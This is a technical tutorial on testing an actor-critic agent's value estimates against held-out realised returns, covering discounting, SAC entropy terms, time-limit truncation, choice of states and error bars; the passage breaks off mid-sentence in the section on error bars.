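# Checking a Reinforcement Learning Critic's Value Estimates Against Realised Returns

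## What a critic predicts and what an agent receives

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's joint angles or the pixels of a game screen), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, and the next state. An episode is a run from a starting state to a terminal one. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may always pick the same action in a given state or draw one at random.

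Actor-critic methods train two functions together, and both are now almost always neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current step onward, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with high predicted reward. Anyone who can run the agent can check these predictions by running new episodes, adding up the rewards, and comparing the totals with what the critic predicted.

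### Returns and true values

The critic forecasts the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the discount factor with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end. With γ = 0, only the last step out has any value. With γ = 1, both directions are worth the same from the middle square, since the agent can always turn round and reach the exit later. With γ = 0.9, stepping towards the exit is worth 1 from the nearest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the furthest, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest route.

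The environment, and often the policy, is random, so two episodes from the same starting point can yield different returns. The true value is the average return over that randomness. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The difference Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. Outside toy problems, nobody observes a true value directly. An episode gives only a realised return, which is a single noisy sample of that value.

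In one example, a delivery robot's episode lasts three steps. The two travel steps each give a reward of −1 for the energy used, and the final handover gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the returns are easiest to calculate backwards, starting from the last row of the table.

| Step | Reward | Return from this step | Critic's estimate | Estimate minus return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 | 7.4 | +1.2 |
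| 2 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with this episode's returns, the critic's estimates are a little high early on and a little low at the end. But suppose the handover fails one time in ten and then earns nothing. The true values at steps 3, 2 and 1 are then 9, 7.1 and 5.39, so the critic is too high at every step, by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.01 respectively. Because the handover happened to succeed in this episode, comparing the critic with these returns alone understates its average error by about two thirds.

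The value error at one state-action pair is the critic's estimate minus the true value, Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a). *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition. A tester can instead compute the offset, which is the average of estimate minus realised return over a whole test. For both, a positive result means overestimation and a negative one means underestimation. For the single episode above, the offset is +0.43. Dividing by the absolute value of the average return, here about 8.07, gives a normalised offset of roughly 5%, which allows comparison between tasks with different reward scales. Over many episodes, good and bad luck cancel, and the offset approaches the average value error at the states and actions that the test visits. The episodes have to be held out, meaning that the tester runs them only for the test and never uses them to train,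 tune or select the agent.

Many textbooks, including Murphy's, define the "temporal-difference error" with the opposite sign, as target minus estimate.

### How a critic learns from its own estimates

The obvious way to train a critic is to wait until an episode ends and fit the estimates to the realised returns. This is Monte Carlo learning. It has two drawbacks: the return adds up many random rewards and so varies a great deal, and no learning can happen before the episode is over. Most actor-critic methods take a shortcut through the Bellman equation, which states that the true value of a state-action pair equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the pair that follows. Put the critic's own estimate in place of that next value, and a single transition is enough to form a training target:

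y = r + γ Q′(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the actor picks there, and Q′ is a copy of the critic. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. This is called bootstrapping, because the target y contains one of the critic's own estimates. If s′ is terminal, the second term drops out and y is just the reward.

In the robot example, if we use the current critic in place of the copy, the target at step 1 is −1 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 6.74. The critic's estimate there is 7.4, so the update correctly lowers it, but towards 6.74 rather than the true value of 5.39. The target is too high because it includes the critic's overestimate of 8.6 at step 2.

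When things go well, correct information travels along the same path. Murphy traces this in the corridor, with all estimates starting at zero. The first episode to reach the exit sets the value of the nearest square to 1, the second sets the middle square to 0.9, and the third sets the furthest to 0.81. The effect of the real reward at the exit moves back one square per episode.

The copy Q′ is the target network. Without it, every update to the critic would also shift the critic's own target. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) describes DDPG, an early deep actor-critic method for continuous actions such as motor torques. DDPG changes the copy slowly. After each update, the copy's weights θ′ become τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ much smaller than 1. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger,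 2018) reports tests of several values of τ on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the policy was held fixed, the estimates converged at every speed, though less smoothly without a trailing copy. When the policy was learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge widely.

The other standard device is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which training draws random batches. Consecutive steps of an episode are similar, and random draws break up that similarity. They also let the critic learn from each transition many times. However, most of the stored transitions come from older versions of the actor. The target still reflects the current actor, because a′ is the action that a recent copy of it would take, but the critic may train on states that the current actor seldom visits.

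### What the actor does with the critic

In TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in that 2018 paper, the actor outputs one definite action for each state. Training computes how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in the direction that raises the estimate. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' estimates have some time to stabilise.

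In soft actor-critic (SAC), the actor samples its actions at random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add a bonus to the reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. They train the actor to give more probability to actions with higher estimates. SAC's critic predicts reward plus future entropy bonuses, so its estimate can't be compared directly with a plain sum of rewards.

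In both methods, the actor searches for actions with high value estimates. Some estimates are mistakenly high, and the search finds those actions too, which causes maximisation bias.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) puts the critic to a different use. Its critic estimates V(s), with no action as input, so there is nothing for the actor to climb. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe it, the agent first runs for a stretch of steps. For each step the algorithm computes

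δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up these terms, giving less weight to later ones, to estimate the advantage of the action taken. Actions that turned out better than the critic forecast become more likely, and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. A parameter λ sets how far the estimate relies on observed rewards and how far on the critic. At λ = 1, over a complete episode, the critic's own target is simply the realised return and no bootstrapping remains.

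### Why a critic can fit its targets and still be wrong

A low training loss shows that the critic's estimates are consistent with one another. If the robot's critic estimates values of 7.82, 9.8 and 12, the first target is −1 + 0.9 × 9.8 = 7.82 and the second is −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8, so the loss on the first two transitions is exactly zero. Yet the estimates exceed the true values by 2.43, 2.7 and 3. Only the handover could expose the error, so training cannot reveal it if the replay buffer contains no handovers. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general form of this result in their 2022 paper: if the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy would go on to reach, infinitely many wrong critics satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the available data.

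Even with complete data, a critic can have a small Bellman error and a large value error. The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and it equals the value error at one state-action pair minus γ times the expected value error at the next. Errors of the same sign therefore partly cancel. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of just 1. The 2018 paper shows that the critic's estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the residual errors at each step. When γ is near 1, that sum covers many steps, so small errors can build up.

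No part of a finished episode's realised return comes from the critic, so testing the critic's estimates against that return avoids such circularity.

Researchers have made this comparison since the deep Q-network (DQN), the system that learned to play Atari games from the screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) ran trained DQN agents and found value estimates well above the discounted returns, and vastly above them in some games. Researchers now run the same check on the value models of language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled several continuations from the same partial answer and found critics whose estimates stayed nearly flat while the true chance of success changed sharply. Those critics were trained on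 final outcomes rather than bootstrapped targets, so bootstrapping is evidently not the only cause of error. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) scores critics of language-model agents by how much of the variation in returns they explain on 100 held-out episodes.

### Policy quality, scale and ranking

An offset measures only how far the critic's estimates are from the realised returns, so judging the policy requires looking at the returns themselves. A robot that never delivers anything has an offset of zero if its critic correctly predicts failure. A policy can also be good when the critic's estimates are inaccurate. Lillicrap and colleagues compared DDPG's estimates with the returns on test episodes and found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, where the agent still learned good policies.

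The offset measures scale, or whether the critic's estimates are about the right size. Ranking is a separate property. A critic ranks two actions in a state correctly if it gives the better one the higher estimate.

| | Action A | Action B | Average value error | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 7 | | A |
| Critic 1 | 109 | 107 | +100 | A |
| Critic 2 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 0 | B |

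Critic 1's values are useless as forecasts, but they still lead to the right action. Critic 2 picks the wrong action even though its errors average to zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise note that if every value is too high by the same amount, the preferences between actions don't change and the policy need not get worse. They add that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about their relative values. A large offset is therefore a reason to suspect that the critic ranks actions wrongly, but it doesn't prove it.

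For PPO, the relevant ranking is that of the advantages. *TPPO* (2026), which adapts PPO to language-model reasoning, considers the case of a single reward at the end and no discounting. The advantage at each point in the answer is then the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. If the critic's estimate falls from one point to a later one while the sampled value rises, the two advantages are ranked in the wrong order, regardless of the critic's average offset.

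An ordinary test also provides no direct evidence about alternative actions, because the agent takes only the actions that its actor picks. To find out whether action B would have been better, the tester has to put the agent back in the same state, force it to take B, and let the policy run to the end of the episode. This run is called a continuation. A single continuation is as noisy as any other realised return, so the tester usually needs several.

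## Making the estimate and the return measure the same quantity

A critic estimates the return for a particular policy, discount factor and definition of reward. If the tester computes returns with any of these changed, even a perfect critic will show an offset. Some of these false offsets come from habits that are harmless when the tester only wants to report a score.

Most of the examples below use an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step of a task that never ends. With γ = 0.99, a perfect critic outputs the true value, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, in every state.

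### Running the right policy

The tester should run the policy whose actions appear in the critic's training target. In DDPG and TD3 this is the actor without its exploration noise, so the noise should be off during the test. (TD3 slightly perturbs the action in its target, so its critic actually values a slightly noisy version of the actor.) In SAC the randomness is part of the policy, so the test has to sample actions as training does. Published SAC scores often come from runs with the randomness switched off. For example, *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explores with a random policy and evaluates with a deterministic one. Such runs are fine for scoring, but their returns aren't samples of the value an SAC critic predicts.

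A small amount of randomness in the agent's actions is sometimes worth keeping when measuring returns. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested relatives of DQN on 57 Atari games and let the agent act at random once in a thousand steps. In Breakout, the player has to press "Fire" after losing a life, and without random actions, an agent that always prefers another button at that point will never launch the ball. At this rate, there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one random action over 100 steps, so the returns are close to those of the noiseless policy but not identical.

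DQN and its relatives have no separate actor. They take the action with the highest estimated value, and their training target uses the maximum estimate over the next actions, so they approximate the value of the optimal policy rather than the current one. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared estimates from throughout training with the returns of the final policy. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, object that this comparison requires a converged policy. They instead run the policy that is greedy with respect to the estimates being tested, which works at any stage of training.

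If the critic estimates the optimal policy's value but the return comes from the current greedy policy, an offset between them doesn't necessarily mean the estimate for that state is wrong. Suppose the optimal policy would earn 100 from some state, the greedy policy earns 80, and the estimate is 100. The offset is +20, although the estimate of the optimal value is correct. The critic must still be wrong for some state and action, because if all its estimates equalled the optimal values, the greedy policy would be optimal and would also earn 100. This ambiguity doesn't arise for TD3 or SAC, whose targets use the actor's action.

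### Older checkpoints and stored returns

The actor and the critic should come from the same training checkpoint. A tester who pairs the latest critic with the best saved actor compares one policy's value estimates with another policy's returns.

The replay buffer creates the same problem on a larger scale. It may hold many complete episodes, but older versions of the actor produced most of them. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2021) compared stored returns with current ones in *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*. Their algorithm, EMAC, keeps a table of the realised returns from finished episodes and pulls the critic's estimates slightly towards the stored returns of similar state-action pairs. Every 5,000 steps of a 100,000-step training run, they drew states from the replay buffer and ran the current policy from them for up to 1,000 steps. On two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper,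 the critic's estimates were higher than the current policy's returns, and the stored returns were lower.

A tester relying on the stored returns would have correctly reported overestimation here but exaggerated it, because the gap also includes the policy's improvement since those episodes. With a perfect critic, the entire gap would be due to policy improvement. If the policy had got worse instead, the stored returns would be too high and would hide overestimation. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov use the low stored returns to restrain the critic's estimates during training, which doesn't require the returns to be accurate.

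Stored states are still useful as starting points for new runs. To check a Q-value, the agent has to take the stored action first, or the return will be for a different action.

### Matching the discount and the rewards

Papers usually report scores as undiscounted sums. Over 1,000 steps the example agent scores 1,000, and subtracting that from an estimate of 100 would give a meaningless offset of −900. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) report performance as an undiscounted sum, but to test the critic they compute the discounted return from every state-action pair that the policy visits.

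The discounting has to restart at each of those pairs. The return from step 500 gives full weight to the reward at step 500. If the code keeps counting from the start of the episode, it multiplies that return by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which leaves less than 1% of it.

The tester must process the test rewards the same way as the training rewards. Atari agents typically learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so Nagarajan and colleagues clip the test rewards as well. The tester can't convert the critic's estimates back to raw scores, because clipping turns rewards of 10 and 400 into the same 1. If training instead multiplied every reward by a constant such as 0.1, the tester can divide the estimates by that constant.

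Adding a constant to every reward can change the value by different amounts in different states. An extra 0.1 per step raises the value in the endless task by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. In a task that terminates, it raises the value by less in states near the end, so subtracting one number from every estimate won't correct them all. It is safer to apply the training transformation to the test rewards. Some training code also divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. That measure changes during training, so the tester should save it with the checkpoint and keep it fixed during the test.

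### The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic

The return that matches an SAC critic's estimate is the soft return, which includes the entropy bonuses. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) defines it as

Gₜ = Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ [rᵢ − α log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)], summed over all steps i from t onward.

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action (or its probability density, if actions are continuous), and the temperature α sets how much the bonus counts. For a Q-value the first action is given, so the bonus at step t itself drops out and the matching return is

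rₜ + Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ [rᵢ − α log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)], summed over the steps i after t.

If the bonus averages 0.05 per step, a perfect SAC critic in the endless task outputs 100 + 0.99 × 0.05/0.01 = 104.95. Compared with the plain discounted rewards, it appears to overestimate by 4.95. The offset can also be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1, which makes the bonus a penalty. To remove the offset, the tester records log π(a|s) at every step and adds the missing bonus terms to the return, using the value of α saved with the checkpoint.

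Chen and colleagues build REDQ on SAC, and its critics learn from a target that contains the entropy term. They define the true value using the standard discounted return, however, so the estimate and the return measure different quantities. Anyone repeating the measurement on an SAC-based agent should include the entropy terms in the returns.

Adding only some of the entropy terms to the return doesn't make it match the critic's estimate. According to *MINT* (2026), which concerns multi-step training targets, ending an ordinary sum of rewards with a soft value defines a different target, because the sum leaves out the entropy bonuses for the intermediate steps. A tester can easily make this mistake when using an SAC critic's estimate to stand in for the rest of an unfinished episode.

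### Choosing which critic output to test

TD3 and SAC train two critics, and some methods train more. Suppose the two critics output 97 and 107 for a state-action pair whose true value is 100. The minimum is 3 too low, the mean is 2 too high, and the second critic alone is 7 too high. The sign of the offset can therefore depend on which of these estimates the tester uses.

The best default is to test the output that the actor learns to increase, since errors there directly affect behaviour. REDQ usually trains ten critics. Its target uses the lower estimate of two critics drawn at random, but its actor learns from the mean of all ten, and Chen and colleagues test that mean. Nagarajan and colleagues average their two sets of estimates and run the greedy policy for that average. Waltz and Okhrin test each member of their ensemble separately, with its own greedy policy, and then average the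 results. All of these choices keep the estimate matched to the policy, which would not be the case if the estimates came from one member and the returns from another member's greedy policy.

The target network is a poor choice unless the tester wants to study the training targets. If τ = 0.005, each update moves it only 0.5% of the way towards the main critic, so the target network's estimates tend to be too low while values are rising.

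### Episodes that stop at a time limit

Simulators often stop an episode at a time limit although the task could continue. Suppose the endless task stops after 1,000 steps. A state with k steps left then has a realised return of 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which falls short of the true value by 100 × 0.99ᵏ. The shortfall is only 0.004 at the first step, but it is 36.6 with 100 steps left and 99 at the last step. Its average over the episode is

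(100/1000) × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 9.9.

A perfect critic therefore shows an offset of +9.9, or 11% of the average return, which a tester could easily mistake for maximisation bias.

This reasoning holds only if the time limit isn't part of the task. If the task has a real deadline and the agent can observe the time remaining, the shorter return needs no correction.

The tester also has to know how training handled the time limit. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots with SAC, describes how estimates become biased when training code treats a time-out as a real failure, because the target drops all future value at that step. In the endless task, one transition in 1,000 would wrongly count as terminal. A critic without elapsed time as an input would then settle at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91.0. The average truncated return is 90.1, so the two mistakes would nearly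 cancel, and the test would show an offset of just +0.9 for a critic that is actually 9 too low. Fixing only the test would make the critic look worse.

The cleanest remedy is to let the test episodes run past the limit and score only the states before it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the extra length. If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute value, and the missing tail may be worth at most η, the limit has to rise from T to

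T + ln(η(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ, rounded up.

In the example, a tolerance of η = 1 requires 459 extra steps. At γ = 0.999, the same relative tolerance, 1% of the value, requires 4,603. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov do something similar when filling their table of returns. At a time limit, the agent takes extra steps that training ignores, so late states have as many rewards after them as early ones. Li, Wang and colleagues raise the limit to 1,500 steps for their critic test and start from 20 state-action pairs drawn from 100 that the policy has visited.

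Longer episodes help much less if the tester still scores every state, because returns near the end of each episode remain incomplete. Even with 10,000-step episodes, the false offset is about 1.

If the limit is fixed, the tester can leave out the last few hundred states of each truncated episode. The tester should keep every state from episodes that end naturally, because their returns are complete. Truncated episodes should not be discarded altogether, because for a walking robot they are the ones in which it stayed on its feet.

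The remaining option is to add the critic's own estimate at the cut, discounted by γᵏ. A perfect critic then shows no false offset. But the return now contains the critic's output, so part of any real error cancels. If the critic is too high by c everywhere, the completed return is too high by γᵏc, and the test detects only c(1 − γᵏ). The table compares the remedies for a perfect critic and for one that is 20 too high in every state.

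| Treatment of the 1,000-step limit | Offset of a perfect critic | Offset of a critic that is 20 too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.9 | +29.9 |
| Run 10,000 steps, score every state | +1.0 | +21.0 |
| Run 1,459 steps, score the first 1,000 states | +0.1 | +20.1 |
| Leave out the last 300 states | +0.7 | +20.7 |
| Leave out the last 500 states | +0.1 | +20.1 |
| Add the critic's estimate at the cut | 0 | +18.0 |

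The last method gets worse as episodes get shorter. With a limit of 100 steps, the critic that is 20 too high would show an offset of only +7.4. Waltz and Okhrin use short runs completed in this way to adjust a setting during training. They acknowledge that such returns are generally biased, but found them more practical because they don't require full episodes and work in tasks that never end. That choice is sensible for a training signal, but a final test can usually use longer runs.

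Nagarajan and colleagues also add the critic's estimate at the cut, but it has little effect in their setting. Their episodes stop after 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. In a truncated episode, the discount reduces the added estimate to less than 0.005 for over 98% of the state-action pairs. In the 1,000-step example, the discount factor γᵏ is that small for only 47% of states. Across more than 1,000 training runs with 200 evaluation phases each, they found that the limit never applied in 37 of the 57 games and affected only one or two episodes in four others. In some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned nothing but stayed alive until the limit, so the cut didn't change the result.

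Each evaluation phase in their procedure lasts 125,000 steps, and they discard the episode still running at the end. Long episodes are more likely to be cut off this way, which biases the sample towards short ones. Anyone using the procedure elsewhere can avoid this bias by fixing the number of episodes in advance instead.

A tester who adds a value estimate where the return is cut off should store the final state and compute its value later, using the actor and critic under test. *Bridging the Gap* recommends the same for SAC training, because a value stored during data collection becomes outdated as both networks change.

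### What counts as held out

A correctly computed return can still be unsuitable if the episode has already influenced the agent. A critic that has trained on an episode may have fitted its chance events, which would make its estimates look more accurate than they would on a new episode. The test therefore needs new random seeds, which should also produce new starting states, because in a deterministic simulator a deterministic policy that starts from an old state repeats the old episode. Chen and colleagues run separate analysis episodes from different random starting states for this purpose.

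Episodes used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't be reused to check its critic, because the choice favours checkpoints whose measured returns were high by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true average return of 100, and their measured averages scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the ten will measure about 107.7 on average, so a perfect critic checked against the same episodes would appear to underestimate by 7.7. Li, Wang and colleagues train a family of policies, run each for ten episodes, and report the best average as the agent's performance, which is biased upward for the same reason. They then measure the critic's error on new episodes run with the selected policy, so this bias doesn't affect the offset.

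Once Waltz and Okhrin use a run to tune their training parameter, that run is also training data, even though no network was fitted to it directly. The number of new episodes a test needs depends on how noisy the returns are, which the next section covers.

### Checklist

- Load the actor and critic from the same checkpoint, along with the reward statistics and, for SAC, the value of α.
- Run the policy that the critic's target assumes: DDPG and TD3 without exploration noise, SAC with sampled actions, and DQN with the greedy policy of the estimates under test.
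- When starting from a stored state-action pair, take the stored action first. Never use the stored return.
- Apply the training discount, clipping and scaling to the test rewards, and restart the discounting at every scored state.
- For an SAC critic's Q-values, add the entropy bonus at every step after the first.
- Decide which critic output to test before looking at the results, and report the choice.
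- Establish whether the time limit is part of the task and how training treated it. If it isn't part of the task, run past it and score only the earlier states.
- If the critic's estimate has to complete a return, report how often this happened and how much weight the estimate carried.
- Use new seeds and starting states, and keep the results out of training, tuning and checkpoint selection.
- Try the code on a case with a known answer. In a task that never terminates, replace every reward with 1 and the critic with the constant 1/(1 − γ), leaving out any entropy terms. The offset should be close to zero.

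## Running the test and putting an error bar on the offset

The test takes only a few lines of code. The error bar needs more care, because an episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 differences between estimate and return but only a handful of independent ones.

### The procedure

1. Load the actor and critic from one checkpoint and freeze them. Also freeze anything else that changes while the agent runs, such as running averages that rescale its observations. Fix the number of episodes, m, in advance.
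2. Start an episode with a new seed and let the actor play to the end. At every step, store the reward rₜ and the critic's estimate qₜ, which is Q(sₜ, aₜ) or, for a PPO critic, V(sₜ).
3. Compute the returns backwards. Set G to 0 at the terminal state. Then go from the last step to the first, each time replacing G with rₜ + γG. The result at step t is Gₜ.
4. Subtract to get dₜ = qₜ − Gₜ.
5. For each episode i, save the number of scored steps nᵢ, the sum of the differences Sᵢ and the sum of the returns.
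6. After m episodes, add up all the Sᵢ and divide by the total number of scored steps, N.

Step 3 needs the corrections from the previous section if episodes stop at a time limit or SAC adds entropy bonuses. For a 1,000-step episode, working backwards takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, whereas summing forwards from every step would take about 500,000 additions. Waltz and Okhrin give similar pseudocode for Q-learning and suggest running it at regular intervals during training to show how the offset changes.

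Step 6 gives long episodes more weight. Suppose a walking robot stays up for 1,000 steps in one episode, with an average difference of +1, and falls after 100 steps in another, with an average of +12. The average over steps is (1,000 × 1 + 100 × 12)/1,100 = +2, but the average over episodes is +6.5. Chen and colleagues average over steps, as do Waltz and Okhrin. That is the natural choice for measuring the difference at a typical state, but it nearly hides the large difference in the episode where the robot falls. If episode lengths vary a lot, both averages are worth reporting.

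### Offset, normalised offset and root mean squared error

With sums running over all N scored steps, and Ḡ as the average return over the same steps, the three usual summaries are:

offset: b = (1/N) Σ (qₜ − Gₜ)

normalised offset: b / |Ḡ|

root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (qₜ − Gₜ)²]

Chen and colleagues normalise the offset because returns can change a great deal during training, so an offset that is large relative to the returns early on may be trivial later.

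The normalised offset is misleading when the average return is near zero. In the endless task from the previous section, every state is worth 100, so an offset of 4 is 4%. Subtracting 0.99 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but lowers every value to 1. The offset is still 4, but the normalised offset is now 400%. The same problem occurs in a game where wins and losses cancel out, or early in training, when an agent earns almost nothing. In these cases it is better to report the raw offset next to the standard deviation of the returns.

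### Three ways to choose the states

The procedure above scores every state in fresh episodes. It only requires running the agent, so it also works on a physical robot. It covers the states the policy visits, which are usually the ones the tester cares about. However, it gives only one return per state and no information about states the policy avoids.

Another option is to draw starting states from the replay buffer and run the current policy from each. This tests the critic on the states it trains on, including those that only older actors visited. If the agent takes the stored action first, the run tests the estimates that the critic fits to data. If it takes the current actor's action, the run tests the estimates that the actor learns from, because TD3 and SAC update the actor on buffer states. Only the starting state-action pair should count, since the current policy chose the rest of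 the run, so a run of up to 1,000 steps produces a single difference.

The last option is to run many continuations from each of a few fixed states, which measures the value error at each of those states. Li, Wang and colleagues run 20 continuations of up to 1,500 steps from each of 20 state-action pairs, which they choose from 100 visited pairs. If those 100 came from consecutive steps, they would cover only a tenth of a 1,000-step episode, which is a narrow basis for an overall average.

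Li, Yan and colleagues use this design on a much larger scale to test critics of language models. They stop each of 64 responses at 19 intermediate points, which gives 1,216 states. From each state they sample 128 continuations, then add 64 at a time until the 95% interval for the success rate is no wider than ±0.04 or the total reaches 256. The test therefore takes between about 156,000 and 311,000 continuations. If half the continuations from a state succeed, the interval is still about ±0.06 after 256 continuations.

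| Design | What it measures | Cost of a typical test | Resettable simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in fresh episodes | Average value error where the policy goes | 50 episodes × 1,000 steps = 50,000 steps | Not needed |
| Starting states from the replay buffer | Average value error on training states | 1,000 starts × 1,000 steps = 1,000,000 steps | Needed |
| Many continuations from fixed states | Value error at each chosen state | 20 states × 20 continuations × 1,500 steps = 600,000 steps | Needed |

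Resetting a simulator takes more than the observation in the replay buffer. A camera image, for example, doesn't determine how fast a robot's joints are moving, so the tester has to save the simulator's full internal state. If the saved state includes the random number generator, the tester has to reseed it for each continuation, or the continuations will all be identical. Language models are easier to reset because the text so far is the whole state.

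### Why a perfect critic still shows scatter

The difference between an estimate and a return has two parts:

q − G = [Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)] − [G − Q^π(s, a)] = e − ε

The first part, e, is the value error. The second, ε, is the luck in that particular run. For any given state and action, luck averages to zero whatever the value error is. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up:

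Var(q − G) = Var(e) + E[Var(G | s, a)]

The last term is the average variance of the return once the state and action are known. It doesn't depend on the critic, so returns scatter around even a perfect critic's estimates if the environment or the policy is random.

In the delivery robot example from the first section, the handover is worth 10 and fails one time in ten, so the return at that step has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. Discounting reduces the variance to 7.29 one step earlier and 5.90 at the start. The mean of the three variances is 7.40, so even a perfect critic would have an RMSE of √7.40 ≈ 2.72. The critic in the example, with value errors of 2.01, 1.5 and 0.5, has an RMSE of 3.09. An RMSE of about 3 is therefore weak evidence against a critic unless the tester knows how much of it is luck. Chen and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the differences, which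 includes luck in the same way wherever the policy or environment is random.

Running more episodes doesn't remove luck from the RMSE as it does from the offset, because squares are never negative.

### Measuring squared error with two continuations

Two independent continuations from the same state and action make it possible to remove the luck. Both differences contain the same value error, but each has its own luck:

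d₁d₂ = (e − ε₁)(e − ε₂) = e² − eε₁ − eε₂ + ε₁ε₂

The last three terms average to zero, so the product is an unbiased estimate of the squared value error.

At the robot's first step, the critic's value estimate is 7.4. The return is 6.2 if the handover succeeds and −1.9 if it fails, so the estimate exceeds the return by 1.2 or 9.3.

| Two continuations | Probability | Product of differences |
|---|---|---|
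| Both succeed | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| One succeeds | 0.18 | 11.16 |
| Both fail | 0.01 | 86.49 |

The average product is 4.04, which is 2.01². Squaring a single difference instead gives 9.95 on average. With K continuations, the tester can square the average difference and subtract s²/K, where s² is the sample variance of the K returns. The result equals the average product over all pairs of continuations. It can be negative for a single state, so it is best to average over many states before taking the square root.

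The best way to divide a fixed number of continuations depends on what the tester wants to measure. Suppose a critic's value errors average +4 with a standard deviation of 7, and returns from a given state have a standard deviation of 24. The difference between a value estimate and a single return then has a standard deviation of √(49 + 576) = 25, and the mean squared value error is 49 + 16 = 65. The table shows the standard errors from 860 continuations, assuming independent states and normally distributed value errors.

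| Division of 860 continuations | Standard error of the offset | Standard error of the mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|
| 860 states, one each | 0.85 | Cannot separate error from luck |
| 430 states, two each | 0.89 | 31 |
| 43 states, 20 each | 1.35 | 20 |

Rollouts from new states are always at least as useful as repeated rollouts from the same state for estimating the offset, but repeats are more useful here for estimating the squared error because the random variation in returns is so large compared with the value errors.

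Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same split for language-model benchmarks, with questions in place of states. In one of Miller's examples, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Sampling more answers per question can never reduce the variance by more than two thirds in that example.

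### Steps from one episode are not independent

Consecutive returns share nearly all their rewards, because Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. If rewards vary independently from step to step in a long episode, returns k steps apart have a correlation of γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, returns 100 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.37, and the average of 1,000 consecutive returns is only as precise as the average of five or six independent ones. Waltz and Okhrin note that positive correlation within a sample has the same effect as a smaller sample size.

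Anything that lasts for a whole episode, such as an awkward starting position, adds to the correlation. In the robot example, the outcome of the handover, a single chance event, shifts all three differences. They are +1.2, +0.6 and −0.5 if it succeeds and +9.3, +9.6 and +9.5 if it fails.

The remedy is to treat each episode as one observation. Suppose a test has 50 episodes of 1,000 steps and an offset of +4, and the episodes' average differences have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√50 ≈ 1.70. For 50 observations, Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.01 for a 95% interval, so the interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4.

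If the tester treats all 50,000 steps as independent, with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√50,000 ≈ 0.11 and the interval runs from about 3.8 to 4.2. This interval is about 15 times too narrow. The critic may overestimate by anything from almost nothing to more than 7, but the tester would think the offset was known to within a quarter of a point.

If episodes differ in length, the error bar for an average over steps is

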